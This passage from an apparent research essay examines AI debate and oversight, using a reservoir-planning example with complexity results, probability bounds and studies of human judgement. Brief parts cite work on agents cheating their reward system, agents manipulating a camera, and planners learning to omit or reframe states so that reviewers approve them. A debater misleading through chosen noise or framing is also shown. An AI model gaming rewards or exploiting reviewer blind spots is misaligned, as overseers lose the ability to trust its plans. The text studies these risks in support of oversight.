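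These results concern the hardest cases. If the description lists the states one by one, a computer can evaluate a loop-free plan quickly, and anyone can add up the three rows of the reservoir table. Littman and colleagues also mention early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, which suggests that practical shortcuts for NP problems may work here too. For the reservoir, the reviewer will find it harder to check whether the probability of an extreme storm is 0.01 than to do the arithmetic. Under the every-state standard, that probability would not matter.

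### Games against nature

PP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that debate can decide in principle. Christos Papadimitriou's *Games Against Nature* (1985) links the two more closely. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes his model as a variation on a debate. Two players still take turns before a referee, but one of them now makes every move by tossing coins. If the other player's claim is true, that player must be able to win with probability at least 1/2. If it is false, the probability must stay below 1/2 however well they play. The formula behind debate alternated "there is" with "for all". Here a random choice, written R, replaces "for all":

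∃x₁ Rx₂ ∃x₃ Rx₄ … such that Pr[φ(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) is true] ≥ 1/2

The player chooses x₁, a coin toss determines x₂, the player chooses x₃ knowing how the coin fell, and so on. A strategy for this game is a contingent plan because it specifies what to choose after each possible result.

Papadimitriou proved that these games decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, the same class as debates between two skilled opponents. He also proved that, for a certain kind of random process, deciding whether some strategy has an expected cost of at most B is PSPACE-complete. Bounding the expected cost is the planner's version of the expected-loss standard, so planning against chance under that standard is, in this sense, as hard as planning against an enemy.

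The reviewer, however, already has a plan, which fixes every choice marked ∃. Although the two games belong to the same complexity class, refuting that plan takes different evidence in each. A plan that faces an enemy must win against every reply, so a single losing reply refutes it. When the replies are coin tosses, the reviewer has to work out the probability that the plan wins, which again means counting outcomes.

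Debate can still settle a count if the debaters apply the halving procedure to totals. Suppose Alice says that the plan fails in exactly 10,000 of the 1,048,576 equally likely states. She divides the states by the answer to one of the twenty yes-or-no questions and says how many of the failures are in each half, and Bob picks a half whose number is wrong. After twenty rounds, one state remains, and the reviewer checks whether the plan fails there. This requires both debaters to count failures exactly and everyone to accept the probability of each state. Halving cannot supply those probabilities, which for storms have to come from records and forecasts.

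### Ignoring improbable states

A natural compromise is to require success in every state except the very improbable ones. The reviewer might ask for a loss of no more than 15 in every state with a probability of at least 0.02. The reservoir plan then passes, because it does well enough in light and heavy storms, and the extreme storm, with a probability of 0.01, is exempt. With a cut-off of 0.005, the plan fails. Under the 0.02 cut-off, Bob's best move is to argue that extreme storms are at least twice as likely as Alice says. The debate is then about that probability, which the reviewer could ignore under the every-state standard. The reviewer could instead consider the worst case over a range of probabilities, but then someone has to justify the range.

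The effect of the cut-off also depends on how the planner divides up the states. Suppose the plan did badly in heavy storms, and the planner listed them separately for each of five equally likely months. Each month's storm would have a probability of 0.09 / 5 = 0.018, so the cut-off would exempt all five, even though their combined probability would still be 9%.

The reviewer can close this loophole by limiting the total probability of the exempt states. Alice then has to name a set of states with a total probability above 0.98 in which the plan never loses more than 15. Any plan that passes has less than a 2% chance of losing more than 15. Any plan that meets that limit also passes, because Alice can name all the states in which it loses 15 or less. The repaired compromise is therefore a failure limit with a threshold of 15 instead of 100.

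This way of writing the failure limit is still useful because it divides the question into two claims that need different evidence. For the reservoir, Alice claims that the plan loses no more than 15 in light and heavy storms, and that the season's worst storm will be one of these with a probability above 0.98. Bob can refute the claim about losses by finding one branch with a light or heavy storm where the plan loses more than 15. To dispute the claim about probability, he needs evidence of how often extreme storms occur.

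## Why one disputed branch does not settle a weighted plan

Under the expected-loss standard, the reviewer accepts the proposed reservoir rule if its average loss is less than the 15 units that the existing rule loses. Suppose Alice and Bob debate the proposal using the method that worked for the spillway argument, in which Bob picks one branch and the reviewer looks only at that branch.

### A concession that changes nothing

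Bob picks the extreme storm. He shows that the operators would have too much water behind the dam when it hit, the valley would flood, and the loss would be 1,000. Alice agrees, but her expected loss of 10.9 already includes 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 for that storm, so the total stays the same and the reviewer still accepts the plan.

Bob would have won under the every-state standard, but one bad state is not enough for him to win here, because a plan can do terribly in one state and still have a low expected loss.

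Bob might do better by catching Alice in an error. Suppose she had put the loss in an extreme storm at 900. Bob's correction would raise her expected loss from 9.9 to 10.9, which is still below 15. The plan's margin would then be 15 − 10.9 = 4.1. To reverse the verdict, he would have to find an error in a branch's loss larger than this margin divided by the branch's probability. The table changes one loss at a time and keeps the other two as Alice stated them.

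| World state | Probability | Loss Alice states | Loss at which the two rules are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light storm | 0.90 | 0 | About 4.6 |
| Heavy storm | 0.09 | 10 | About 55.6 |
| Extreme storm | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,410 |

Alice could therefore understate the loss in a heavy storm by a factor of five and still be right that her plan is better. If the reviewer ruled against her whenever Bob refuted a single point, as Irving and colleagues propose for debates, Bob could get the better plan rejected by pointing out that error.

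A good branch proves as little about the whole plan as a bad one does. If the reviewer finds that the heavy-storm branch works exactly as Alice said, this confirms 0.9 of the 10.9 units.

Letting Bob choose the branch may not show the reviewer which rule is better, even though in an argument tree his choice is also evidence about the claims he passed over. Suppose Bob picks the branch that adds most to the expected loss, and the reviewer confirms that it adds 10. The other two branches then add at most 10 each, so the expected loss is between 10 and 30. That range includes 15, so the reviewer still doesn't know which rule is better. With 1,000 branches, the range would be 10 to 10,000.

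### Moving two points of probability

Bob has a better line of attack. He accepts every loss in Alice's table but says that heavy storms have a probability of 0.07, not 0.09, and extreme storms 0.03, not 0.01. If he is right, the expected loss is

E[L] = 0.90 × 0 + 0.07 × 10 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 30.7.

The proposed rule is now about twice as costly as the existing one. An engineer who went through every branch would find nothing to correct, because the operators would still release the same amounts of water at the same times, with the same results. The plan is worse only because the storm it handles badly comes more often. (It also breaks the 2% failure limit, for the same reason.)

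A smaller change would be enough to reverse the verdict. Keep the probability of a light storm at 0.90 and write q for the probability of an extreme storm, which leaves 0.10 − q for a heavy one. Then

E[L] = 10 × (0.10 − q) + 1,000 × q = 1 + 990q.

The two rules are equally good when 1 + 990q = 15, so q = 14/990, or about 1.41%. The choice between them depends on whether extreme storms come more often than about once in 71 seasons. Alice says once in 100, and Bob says about once in 33.

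How much one error matters also depends on how narrowly one option beats the other. Li and colleagues make this point with a majority vote among published papers. If Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support a claim, one mistaken paper is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. In their protocol, Bob can win such a debate by showing that Alice's answer is too sensitive to small errors. A plan can be this sensitive too. If Alice had put the probability of an extreme storm at 1.40%, her expected loss would have been 14.86, and raising the probability to 1.42% would have made the existing rule the better one. A dispute over that one probability would then settle the choice between her plan and the existing rule.

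### How far wrong probabilities can move the total

A general bound shows how much damage wrong probabilities can do. It uses the total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. In symbols, with A standing for any event,

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|.

For any plan with bounded losses, the two expected losses then satisfy

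|E_P[L] − E_Q[L]| ≤ (largest loss − smallest loss) × TV(P, Q).

The bound is a standard tool. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Source Compression* (2014) uses it for data compression, and *Deep Inventory Management* (2022) gives a short proof. Subtracting the smallest loss from every loss and dividing by the range puts all the losses between 0 and 1. The expected value of anything between 0 and 1 can differ between P and Q by at most the total variation distance. Multiplying by the range then gives the bound.

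For the reservoir, Alice and Bob differ most on the probability of an extreme storm, so the distance is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02. Losses range from 0 to 1,000, so the error in the expected loss is at most 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The actual difference is 30.7 − 10.9 = 19.8. It is less than 20 because Bob took the extra probability from heavy storms, which have a loss of 10. If he had taken it from light storms, the difference would have been exactly 20.

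The reviewer can also use the bound to find out how accurate the probabilities have to be. Alice's margin is 4.1 and the range is 1,000, so her verdict holds if her distribution is within 0.0041 of the true one. Few seasonal weather forecasts are that accurate. If an extreme storm caused a loss of 100 instead of 1,000, the expected loss would be 1.9 and the margin 13.1, and her distribution could be off by up to 0.131. A plan with a catastrophic branch therefore needs more precise probabilities than one whose worst branch is mild.

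The distance also adds up errors across many states, and each error may be tiny. Suppose another plan has 1,000 world states, which Alice says are equally likely. The plan loses 20 in half of them and nothing in the rest, so she calculates an expected loss of 10. But each bad state actually has a probability of 0.0016, not 0.001, and each good state 0.0004. The true expected loss is therefore 500 × 0.0016 × 20 = 16, which is worse than the existing rule. If Bob corrects the probabilities of one bad state and one good one, the total changes by only 0.0006 × 20 = 0.012, so he would need more than 400 such corrections to raise it from 10 to 15.

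### Debating a sum

Debate can also handle sums by using the halving procedure. Irving and colleagues apply it to the number of primes below some huge number. A computer can quickly check whether one number is prime, but nobody knows a fast way to count the primes in a very long range. Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range, Bob picks a half whose count is wrong, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left.

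Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 0 to 15. There are really six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Along the way, the reviewer only has to check that Alice's two halves add up to the figure she has just given. At the end, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and the reviewer rejects this because 15 = 3 × 5. Bob wins even though her total was wrong by only one. Irving and colleagues suggest the same approach for questions that combine several lines of evidence. One debater summarises the evidence, and the other challenges any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are not sure it works in general.

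The expected loss of a plan is a sum, so the method should apply. Alice says the total is 10.9. Suppose Bob's probabilities are correct, so the true total is 30.7. Alice splits her total into 0.9 for light and heavy storms together and 10 for extreme storms, and Bob disputes the 10. She gets the 10 by multiplying a probability of 0.01 by a loss of 1,000. Both sides agree on the loss, so the only claim left is that an extreme storm has a probability of 0.01. At this point in the debate about primes, the reviewer could divide 15 by 3, but there is no comparable way to test this claim.

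Alice also claims more than the reviewer needs when she states the total exactly. If the true expected loss were 11.2, Bob could prove her figure of 10.9 wrong even though the plan would still be better than the existing rule. She can avoid this by claiming upper limits instead: light storms add nothing, heavy storms add at most 1, and extreme storms add at most 13.5. If all three claims hold, the expected loss is at most 14.5.

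This turns the case for the plan into a conjunctive argument, which Bob can defeat by refuting any one of the three claims. Showing that the valley floods in an extreme storm does not help him, because Alice's limit already allows for a loss of 1,000, so the debate ends at the probability of an extreme storm. To refute her argument, he has to show that this probability is above 1.35%. Even then, the plan could still be the better one if the probability is below about 1.41%.

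### A leaf that nobody can look up

The debate about primes ends at a claim with a fixed answer that the reviewer can check. The probability of an extreme storm is an empirical quantity that no single observation can establish. Most of a contingent plan also goes untested, because only one of the reservoir's three branches will apply this season and nobody will see what would have happened in the other two.

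Probabilities are harder still to check, because seeing a coin land heads does not show whether it was fair. Similarly, if the reviewer waited until the end of the season, they would see only one outcome, which would not settle whether Alice's or Bob's probabilities were right.

| Storm that arrives | Probability according to Alice | Probability according to Bob | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
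| Light | 0.90 | 0.90 | Nothing about who is right |
| Heavy | 0.09 | 0.07 | Weak evidence for Alice, 9 to 7 |
| Extreme | 0.01 | 0.03 | Stronger evidence for Bob, 3 to 1 |

In nine seasons out of ten, the reviewer would learn nothing about which debater is right. The most informative result would be a flood in the valley. Many observations can narrow down a probability, but collecting them is a different procedure from checking the one leaf that an opponent picks.

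Alice could support her figure with an argument tree. She might claim that the rainfall records are genuine, that they cover enough years, and that the climate has not changed since. The reviewer can check at least some of these claims, and if Bob shows that a rain gauge was broken for half the period, her argument for 0.01 fails. In the spillway debate, the reviewer could stop there and decline to accept the claim. But declining a plan is also a decision, because it leaves the operators with the existing rule. That rule costs 15 units every season and is the better choice only if the probability of extreme storms is above 1.41%. Bob has not shown that the probability is that high, because a broken gauge could have missed storms or recorded storms that never happened.

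Theoretical models of debate can avoid this problem by assumption. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a world as a list of features. Two debaters who can see the actual world each reveal one feature per round. The judge can verify each revealed feature and, at the end, estimates the answer from all of them. The debaters score better the closer their own answers are to that estimate. If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the debate is sure to reach the truth, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone.

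The judge in this model knows the correct probability distribution over worlds from the start and updates it without error. In the reservoir case, that distribution is what is in dispute. The model's debaters also know which world they are in, whereas neither Alice nor Bob knows which storm is coming. Kovařík and Carey mention that the model could be extended to debaters with imperfect information, but a judge who already had the right probabilities could calculate the expected loss of a three-branch plan without any debate.

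*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports a similar limit in debates between people about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted each debate to depend on whether one small piece of an argument was correct, so that a dishonest debater would have to avoid any claim that was clearly false on close inspection.

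Barnes and colleagues tried a debate question about the odd behaviour of a slinky (a toy made from a loose spring). Videos showed clearly what happens, but the debaters could not easily find a convincing explanation. The team decided to avoid such questions because it did not expect debate to work when a debater has empirical evidence but cannot say why something is true. Claims about how often storms occur are largely of this kind. They are harder in one way, since one video can show what a slinky does but no single observation can show that a storm comes once in 100 seasons. Both 1% and 3% can remain plausible however closely the reviewer looks.

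### Simulations that involve chance

The planner could get its probabilities from a computer model of the weather. But Irving and colleagues say in a footnote that their version of the halving procedure for simulations works only if the simulation is deterministic.

They explain why later in the paper. If every step of the simulation includes random noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise herself. Suppose the model simulates 30 days, each with an even chance of rain, and she reports 30 dry days. Bob can dispute any day, but the reviewer will find that a dry day was an ordinary result, even though the probability of 30 dry days in a row is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion.

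The reviewer cannot solve this by rejecting improbable sequences, because every sequence of 30 wet and dry days has the same probability, including the ones that look normal. The reviewer can catch Alice by counting the dry days, which should number about 15. Irving and colleagues say that an honest debater could sometimes expose a misleading simulation like this by pointing to a quantity whose random ups and downs fail to cancel out, but they doubt that such a quantity always exists. For example, Alice might choose a season with normal rainfall in which every storm arrives just after the operators have lowered the water.

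Bob could also answer Alice's simulated season with an equally plausible one that ends in a flood, which would show that the result depends on which season the debaters look at. But as Irving and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could use the same tactic against a reasonable sample. Even if the plan floods the valley only once in 10,000 seasons, Bob can find that season and present it. One season with a flood and one without don't show how often floods happen.

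Another solution is to fix the random numbers in advance and make them part of the question. The simulation is then deterministic, and the halving procedure works again. This is why randomness does not contradict the theorem that debate can solve every problem in PSPACE. But Irving and colleagues think that practical AI systems probably could not learn to debate this way, especially about chaotic systems such as weather, in which tiny differences grow into large ones.

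Fixing the random numbers also produces only one season, but an expected loss is an average over many seasons. Suppose Alice runs the model 1,024 times with different random numbers and states the average loss. Bob can dispute the average for one half of the runs, then for a quarter, and reach a single run after ten rounds. Irving and colleagues note that even a simple average requires this many steps. The debaters must also be able to calculate the average for every group of runs, and the reviewer must understand which runs are in each group. Numbering the runs would make the groups clear to the reviewer.

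If all this worked, the debate would establish the average loss in the model. The reviewer would still not know whether extreme storms are as common in reality as in the model, and could not find out by running the model. Irving and colleagues left open how to design a natural debate for simulations that involve chance.

### One debate for each action

Perhaps the reviewer does not have to judge the whole plan at once. For systems that act in the world, such as robots, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action, because the system can work out each action only after taking the one before. The reservoir operators could likewise debate today's release today and tomorrow's release tomorrow, when they know more about the weather.

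Debating only the branch that occurs would save a great deal of work. Once a heavy storm is on its way, nobody would ever have to examine the branches for storms that did not come. In some problems, such as Pollock's game with 300 numbered blocks, this would also give the right answer. Pushing a button for the first time costs $2 and wins $100 with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $53 on average. Pushing one button does not affect any other block, and the rules specify the probabilities, so the reviewer can approve each push without considering the 2^600 possible combinations.

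However, water that the operators keep in June may still be behind the dam when a storm arrives in August. Their first decision is whether to let the reservoir fill, and its value depends on all the storms that might follow. They lose 15 if they keep the reservoir low, while if they fill it they expect to lose 10.9 by Alice's probabilities and 30.7 by Bob's. The debate about the first action is the same as the debate about the whole plan, and it ends at the same disputed probability.

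Littman and colleagues give the standard formula for this dependence. Write V(s, k) for the probability of reaching the goal from state s with k steps left, and t(s, s′) for the probability that the next action in the plan leads from s to s′. Then

V(s, k + 1) = Σ t(s, s′) × V(s′, k),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′. When no steps are left, V is 1 in a goal state and 0 in any other. To judge an action with 30 steps left, the reviewer needs the values with 29 steps left, which depend on those with 28, and so on. With three kinds of weather each day, 30 days allow 3^30 sequences, or about 206 trillion. Many of them would leave the reservoir in the same state, so a computer could group them together, but it would still need the probability of each change in the weather.

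Later debates cannot make up for a mistake in the first. When the forecast shows an extreme storm, Alice and Bob can debate how much water to release. If the first mistake has already left the reservoir too full, the valley will flood even if the reviewer chooses correctly in every later debate.

The same dependence arises in research on training AI systems. *MONA* (2025) proposes training an agent to pursue only short-term reward, so that it does not learn long schemes for cheating its reward system. To keep the agent useful over longer periods, the method includes in the reward for each action an overseer's estimate of how much that action improves future prospects. Strategies that the overseer cannot understand would earn no extra approval, so the agent has no reason to learn them. But the overseer has to do the forecasting, so someone scoring the decision to fill the reservoir would have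 to know how likely an extreme storm was.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes an overseer who has information about a longer period than the agent does. In its test environment, an agent could cheat by manipulating a camera, but it never did so with ideal approval from such an overseer. The reservoir's reviewer is in the opposite position, because the planner forecasts better than the reviewer does.

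The same paper describes a range of ways for an overseer to decide on approval. At one end, the overseer relies entirely on predictions about what the agent should do. At the other, the overseer bases approval on results, which makes the method almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. For the reservoir, an overseer who relies on predictions needs the disputed probability, and one who relies on results has to wait for storms that may not come for decades.

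## Listing the world states and estimating their probabilities

The dispute over Alice's plan came down to the probability of an extreme storm, with the verdict changing at about 1.41%. Both debaters assumed that her table listed the right world states, which a reviewer should check first. Two of the states could occur together, something might happen that has no row in the table, or the operators might not know which state they are in. Any of these can make the expected loss wrong even if the planner has described every branch correctly. Checking that the probabilities add up to 1 will not reveal these errors, because a planner can divide 1 among any list of rows.

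### States that overlap

Suppose Alice had listed "a heavy storm early in the season" and "a heavy storm late in the season" as separate states, each with a probability of 0.05. Some seasons have both. If the two storms are independent, this happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so at least one heavy storm comes in 9.75% of seasons instead of 10%. That error is small, but the plan also has two branches for a season with both storms, and neither fits it. The first branch may call for holding back flood water and releasing it slowly, while the second depends on the reservoir having room to spare when the late storm arrives.

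Alice's actual table avoids this because it sorts each season by its worst storm. If she defines "heavy" and "extreme" by measured inflow, no season belongs in two rows.

Debate works well for checking that no two states can occur together, because the claim is a conjunction that must hold for every pair of states. Twenty states form 190 pairs, but Bob can refute the claim by describing one season that fits two of the states.

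### A state that nobody listed

It is harder to check that the list covers every state. Suppose the planner left c3, the claim that the gates will work, out of the spillway argument. The other two premises would still be true if the gates were stuck shut, so a careful reviewer can see that the conclusion does not follow. A missing premise usually shows up as an invalid inference like this one, but a missing state leaves every listed branch intact, and its probability is counted in another row.

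Suppose the hillside above the reservoir sometimes slides into the water in seasons when the storms are all light. If the reservoir is full, the slide pushes a wave over the dam and floods the valley, with a loss of 1,000. If the water is low, the wave stays behind the dam and the existing rule loses its usual 15. Such seasons have a probability of 0.005, which Alice counted as part of the 0.90 for light storms. The expected loss of her plan is really

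E[L] = 0.895 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 15.9.

The existing rule is now better. An engineer who tested the plan against light, heavy and extreme storms would have found that it performed exactly as Alice said.

Alice's list did include the season with the landslide, because that season's worst storm was light. But a list can cover all the weather and still omit other things that affect the loss, such as landslides. The states have to separate any two seasons in which the plan's results differ enough to matter.

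A very rare state can still matter. Alice's margin is 4.1, so an unlisted state with a loss of 1,000 reverses the verdict if its probability is above 0.41%, or about once in 244 seasons. With a loss of 5,000, the threshold falls to about once in 1,220 seasons, and few rivers have records that long.

Bob can always show that a list is incomplete by naming another possible event, such as a meteorite hitting the dam. If one unlisted state were enough to reject a plan, no plan would pass. Alice can make her list complete by adding a row for "anything else", but she then has to give that row a probability and a loss. If the worst possible disaster would mean a loss of 5,000, she can be sure of her verdict only if the probability of "anything else" is below 0.082%, and she would have to defend that figure for events nobody has thought of. Bob's examples then count only in proportion to their probability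 and loss, so the meteorite adds almost nothing to the total, while the landslide adds 5.

### States the operators cannot recognise

Sorting seasons by their worst storm prevents overlap, but the operators cannot use this definition during the season. When a heavy storm approaches in July, they do not know whether an extreme one will follow in August. They can only follow a rule about the forecast storm, so the plan branches on forecasts, and its branches match the states in the table only when the forecasts are right.

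Suppose the operators mistake one extreme storm in five for a heavy one. They release too little water before the peak, and the loss is 5,000 instead of 1,000. The expected loss becomes

E[L] = 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.008 × 1,000 + 0.002 × 5,000 = 18.9.

Every branch still works in the storm it was written for. The extra loss comes from following the heavy-storm branch in an extreme storm. The existing rule is better once the operators misread more than about one extreme storm in ten.

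| Version of the reservoir plan | Expected loss | Probability of losing more than 100 | Better than the existing rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Alice describes it | 10.9 | 1.0% | Yes |
| With the landslide included | 15.9 | 1.5% | No |
| With one extreme storm in five misread | 18.9 | 1.0% | No |
| With both | 23.9 | 1.5% | No |

All four versions pass the 2% failure limit, and misread storms do not even change the probability that it restricts.

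The operators could try to fix this by treating doubtful storms as extreme. Suppose they then misread only one extreme storm in 20 but treat three heavy storms in ten as extreme. Each of these false alarms costs 60 instead of 10 because the operators release water they could have kept. Heavy storms now add 0.063 × 10 + 0.027 × 60 = 2.25, and extreme storms add 0.0095 × 1,000 + 0.0005 × 5,000 = 12. The total is 14.25, so the plan is again slightly better than the existing rule. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often the operators will make each kind of mistake, which Alice's table doesn't show.

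The cautious rule also depends on operators continuing to follow it. Only 26% of the storms they treat as extreme would really be extreme, because heavy storms are nine times as common. Operators may expect most alarms to be genuine, because people neglect such base rates when they judge probability by resemblance (here, by how much a storm looks like an extreme one), as *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) describes. After several false alarms, they may stop following the rule and go back to misreading one extreme storm in five.

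### What people leave out of account

Once the list of states is in order, someone has to estimate their probabilities. Records can supply some of them, but people have to judge the rest. Experiments since the 1970s have found that these judgements depend on how the list is written.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams that engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail. Their trees showed why a car might fail to start and had between four and eight branches. One version had seven: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". The researchers asked people to imagine 100 cases of a car failing to start and to divide them among the branches. Another group did the same with three of the branches removed.

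Suppose, for illustration, that people with the full tree put 30 cases under those three branches and 10 under "all other problems". People with the shorter tree should then put 40 under "all other problems". In the experiments, people with the shorter tree largely failed to account for the missing branches and put too few cases in that category. Fischhoff and colleagues found this with experienced car mechanics as well as college students, so unfamiliarity with engines cannot be the whole explanation. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study that calls the effect pruning bias, reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but still did not adjust fully for the omissions.

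An "anything else" row in the reservoir table may therefore do little to protect the reviewer. The row makes the list complete, but people tend to give such a row too little probability, and a landslide probability of only 0.41% is enough to reverse the verdict. The bias may differ in size for reservoirs, because the people in these experiments were explaining a failure that had already happened, whereas the reviewer must judge how likely a failure is.

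Adding detail has the opposite effect. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a branch more important when they saw it split in two. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) gives a general account of such results. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give the same event different probabilities when it is described differently. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" more probable than death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same.

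One possible explanation is that people take the longer description as a hint that the listed causes are common. To rule this out, the researchers told people to take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. People knew that the researchers hadn't picked the digit, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

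Tversky and Koehler call splitting a description in this way "unpacking". Unpacking an event raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it. When a reviewer judges only two possibilities, such as an extreme storm and no extreme storm, the two probabilities tend to add up to 1. With more than two, the judged probabilities of the parts tend to add up to more than that of the whole. The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies, so the reviewer has some reason to ask how many seasons in 1,000 will have an extreme storm rather than how probable one is.

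Later experiments found that unpacking an event into unlikely examples had the opposite effect, making people judge the whole event less probable. Describing the danger to the reservoir as "a landslide, a meteorite or some other accident" might therefore make it seem less likely.

### Moving an estimate without a false statement

A planner who chooses how to divide up the states can use these effects without saying anything untrue. Alice, who wants the reviewer to think extreme storms are rare, can leave them as one row and split the light-storm seasons into many, such as seasons with a dry July or a wet September. People dividing probability among the items on a list tend to start from equal shares and adjust too little, and even leading experts in decision analysis do this to some extent. Each extra row for light storms therefore lowers the starting share for extreme storms.

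Suppose a reviewer has good evidence for Alice's original probabilities but unknowingly gives 5% weight to an equal split across the rows and 95% to the evidence. With three rows, the reviewer's probability of an extreme storm is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1/3 ≈ 2.6%. If Alice divides the light-storm seasons into 18 kinds, the list has 20 rows and the probability falls to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1/20 = 1.2%.

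| Rows in Alice's list | Reviewer's probability of a heavy storm | Reviewer's probability of an extreme storm | Expected loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.2% | 2.6% | 27.2 | Reject |
| 20 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 12.9 | Accept |

The evidence, the storms and the instructions to the operators are the same in both cases. Here the longer list even brings the reviewer's estimate closer to the correct figure, but if extreme storms were as common as Bob says, the same technique would make the estimate too low.

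Bob can do the reverse by unpacking the extreme storm into a stalled weather front, the remains of a hurricane and heavy rain on melting snow. Neither debater can refute the other's list, because both lists are accurate. The reviewer can test for the effect by estimating the probabilities under two different lists. If one estimate is above 1.41% and the other is below it, the reviewer's judgement is not steady enough to choose between the rules.

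This can happen even if the planner does not intend to mislead. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI agents do safety research without trying to sabotage it, training on human approval still concentrates their errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A planner trained to get its plans approved could similarly learn to leave out states whose absence reviewers would not notice, or to divide the remaining states in whatever way wins approval. This is an argument about what such training rewards, and Bowkis and colleagues do not report an experiment with planners.

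### Rare events and long chains

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how often 41 causes of death occur. Participants overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. They also exaggerated the frequency of some causes relative to others that were equally common, which the researchers attributed partly to how memorable each cause was and how often people had been exposed to it. People who were told to avoid these biases could not do so.

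A reviewer who remembers a famous dam disaster may therefore overestimate the probability of an extreme storm, and an error of half a percentage point is enough to make them reject a good plan. This is consistent with the fault-tree results if the errors depend on whether a danger is named. Reviewers would then give too much weight to a vivid disaster with its own row and too little to "all other problems", so a single planner's list can produce both errors.

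Another bias affects events made up of several others. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the whole series to be too close to that of each event in it. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

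For example, if seven independent steps each succeed with probability 0.9, all seven succeed with probability 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. Someone whose estimate stays close to the figures for a single step, 0.9 for success or 0.1 for failure, will greatly underestimate the 0.52 chance that at least one step fails.

Both mistakes make a plan look better than it is. The reservoir's heavy-storm branch depends on the forecast, the release and the outlet. If each works with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the branch works only about 86% of the time. Suppose also that ten unlisted dangers each have a 0.1% chance of occurring in any season, independently. At least one will then occur in about 1% of seasons, as often as Alice expects an extreme storm.

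### Reviewers who know the planner is usually right

A reviewer facing a more capable planner also has to decide how far to trust it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people checking answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people assigned probabilities to the possible answers to difficult questions before and after talking with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of them first read the system's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the system got wrong.

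In the second study, people read the system's long answers and could check its claims online. They became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Rainfall records would not lead a reservoir reviewer to consider the hillside, but a reviewer who looks up Alice's rainfall figures might likewise become more confident in her plan, especially if the search starts from her list of storms.

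Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI system did better than either the people or the system alone. They concluded that part of the benefit probably came from knowledge that the people had and the system lacked. Someone who grew up in the valley might know about an old landslide and add it to the list. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink as systems improve. Their results support letting Bob argue for states that Alice left out, at least when she is wrong. However, the questions in their first study had definite right answers, unlike questions about the probability of a storm.

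The reviewer could pass the estimates to an AI judge instead. Such a judge should be calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of 1% happen about 1% of the time. It should also be coherent, meaning that its answers obey the laws of probability. The reviewer can test coherence immediately. Suppose a judge puts the probability of an extreme storm at 1.2%. Asked in other ways, it says that 30% of seasons are wet, and that an extreme storm has a probability of 5% in a wet season and 0.2% in any other. These answers imply a probability of

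0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70 × 0.002 = 1.64%.

The direct answer favours Alice's plan and the indirect answer favours the existing rule, so whoever chose the question would have determined the verdict. However, a judge can be coherent and still be wrong. Alice's and Bob's probabilities both obey the laws of probability, but at most one set is correct.

Calibration takes longer to establish, and a good overall record can hide errors in rare events. Suppose a judge has made 1,000 forecasts, including 100 that each gave a rare event a probability of 1%, and three of those rare events happened. The judge's forecasts implied one, so the record is off by only two events in 1,000 forecasts. But if the true rate for such events is 3%, the judge has made the same error that Bob attributes to Alice.

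### A debate game and a war game

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports an experiment that seems to compare arguments with plans directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent's misconduct. They measured the models' skill with Elo ratings, which are used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. They also used the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, as a rough measure of general ability.

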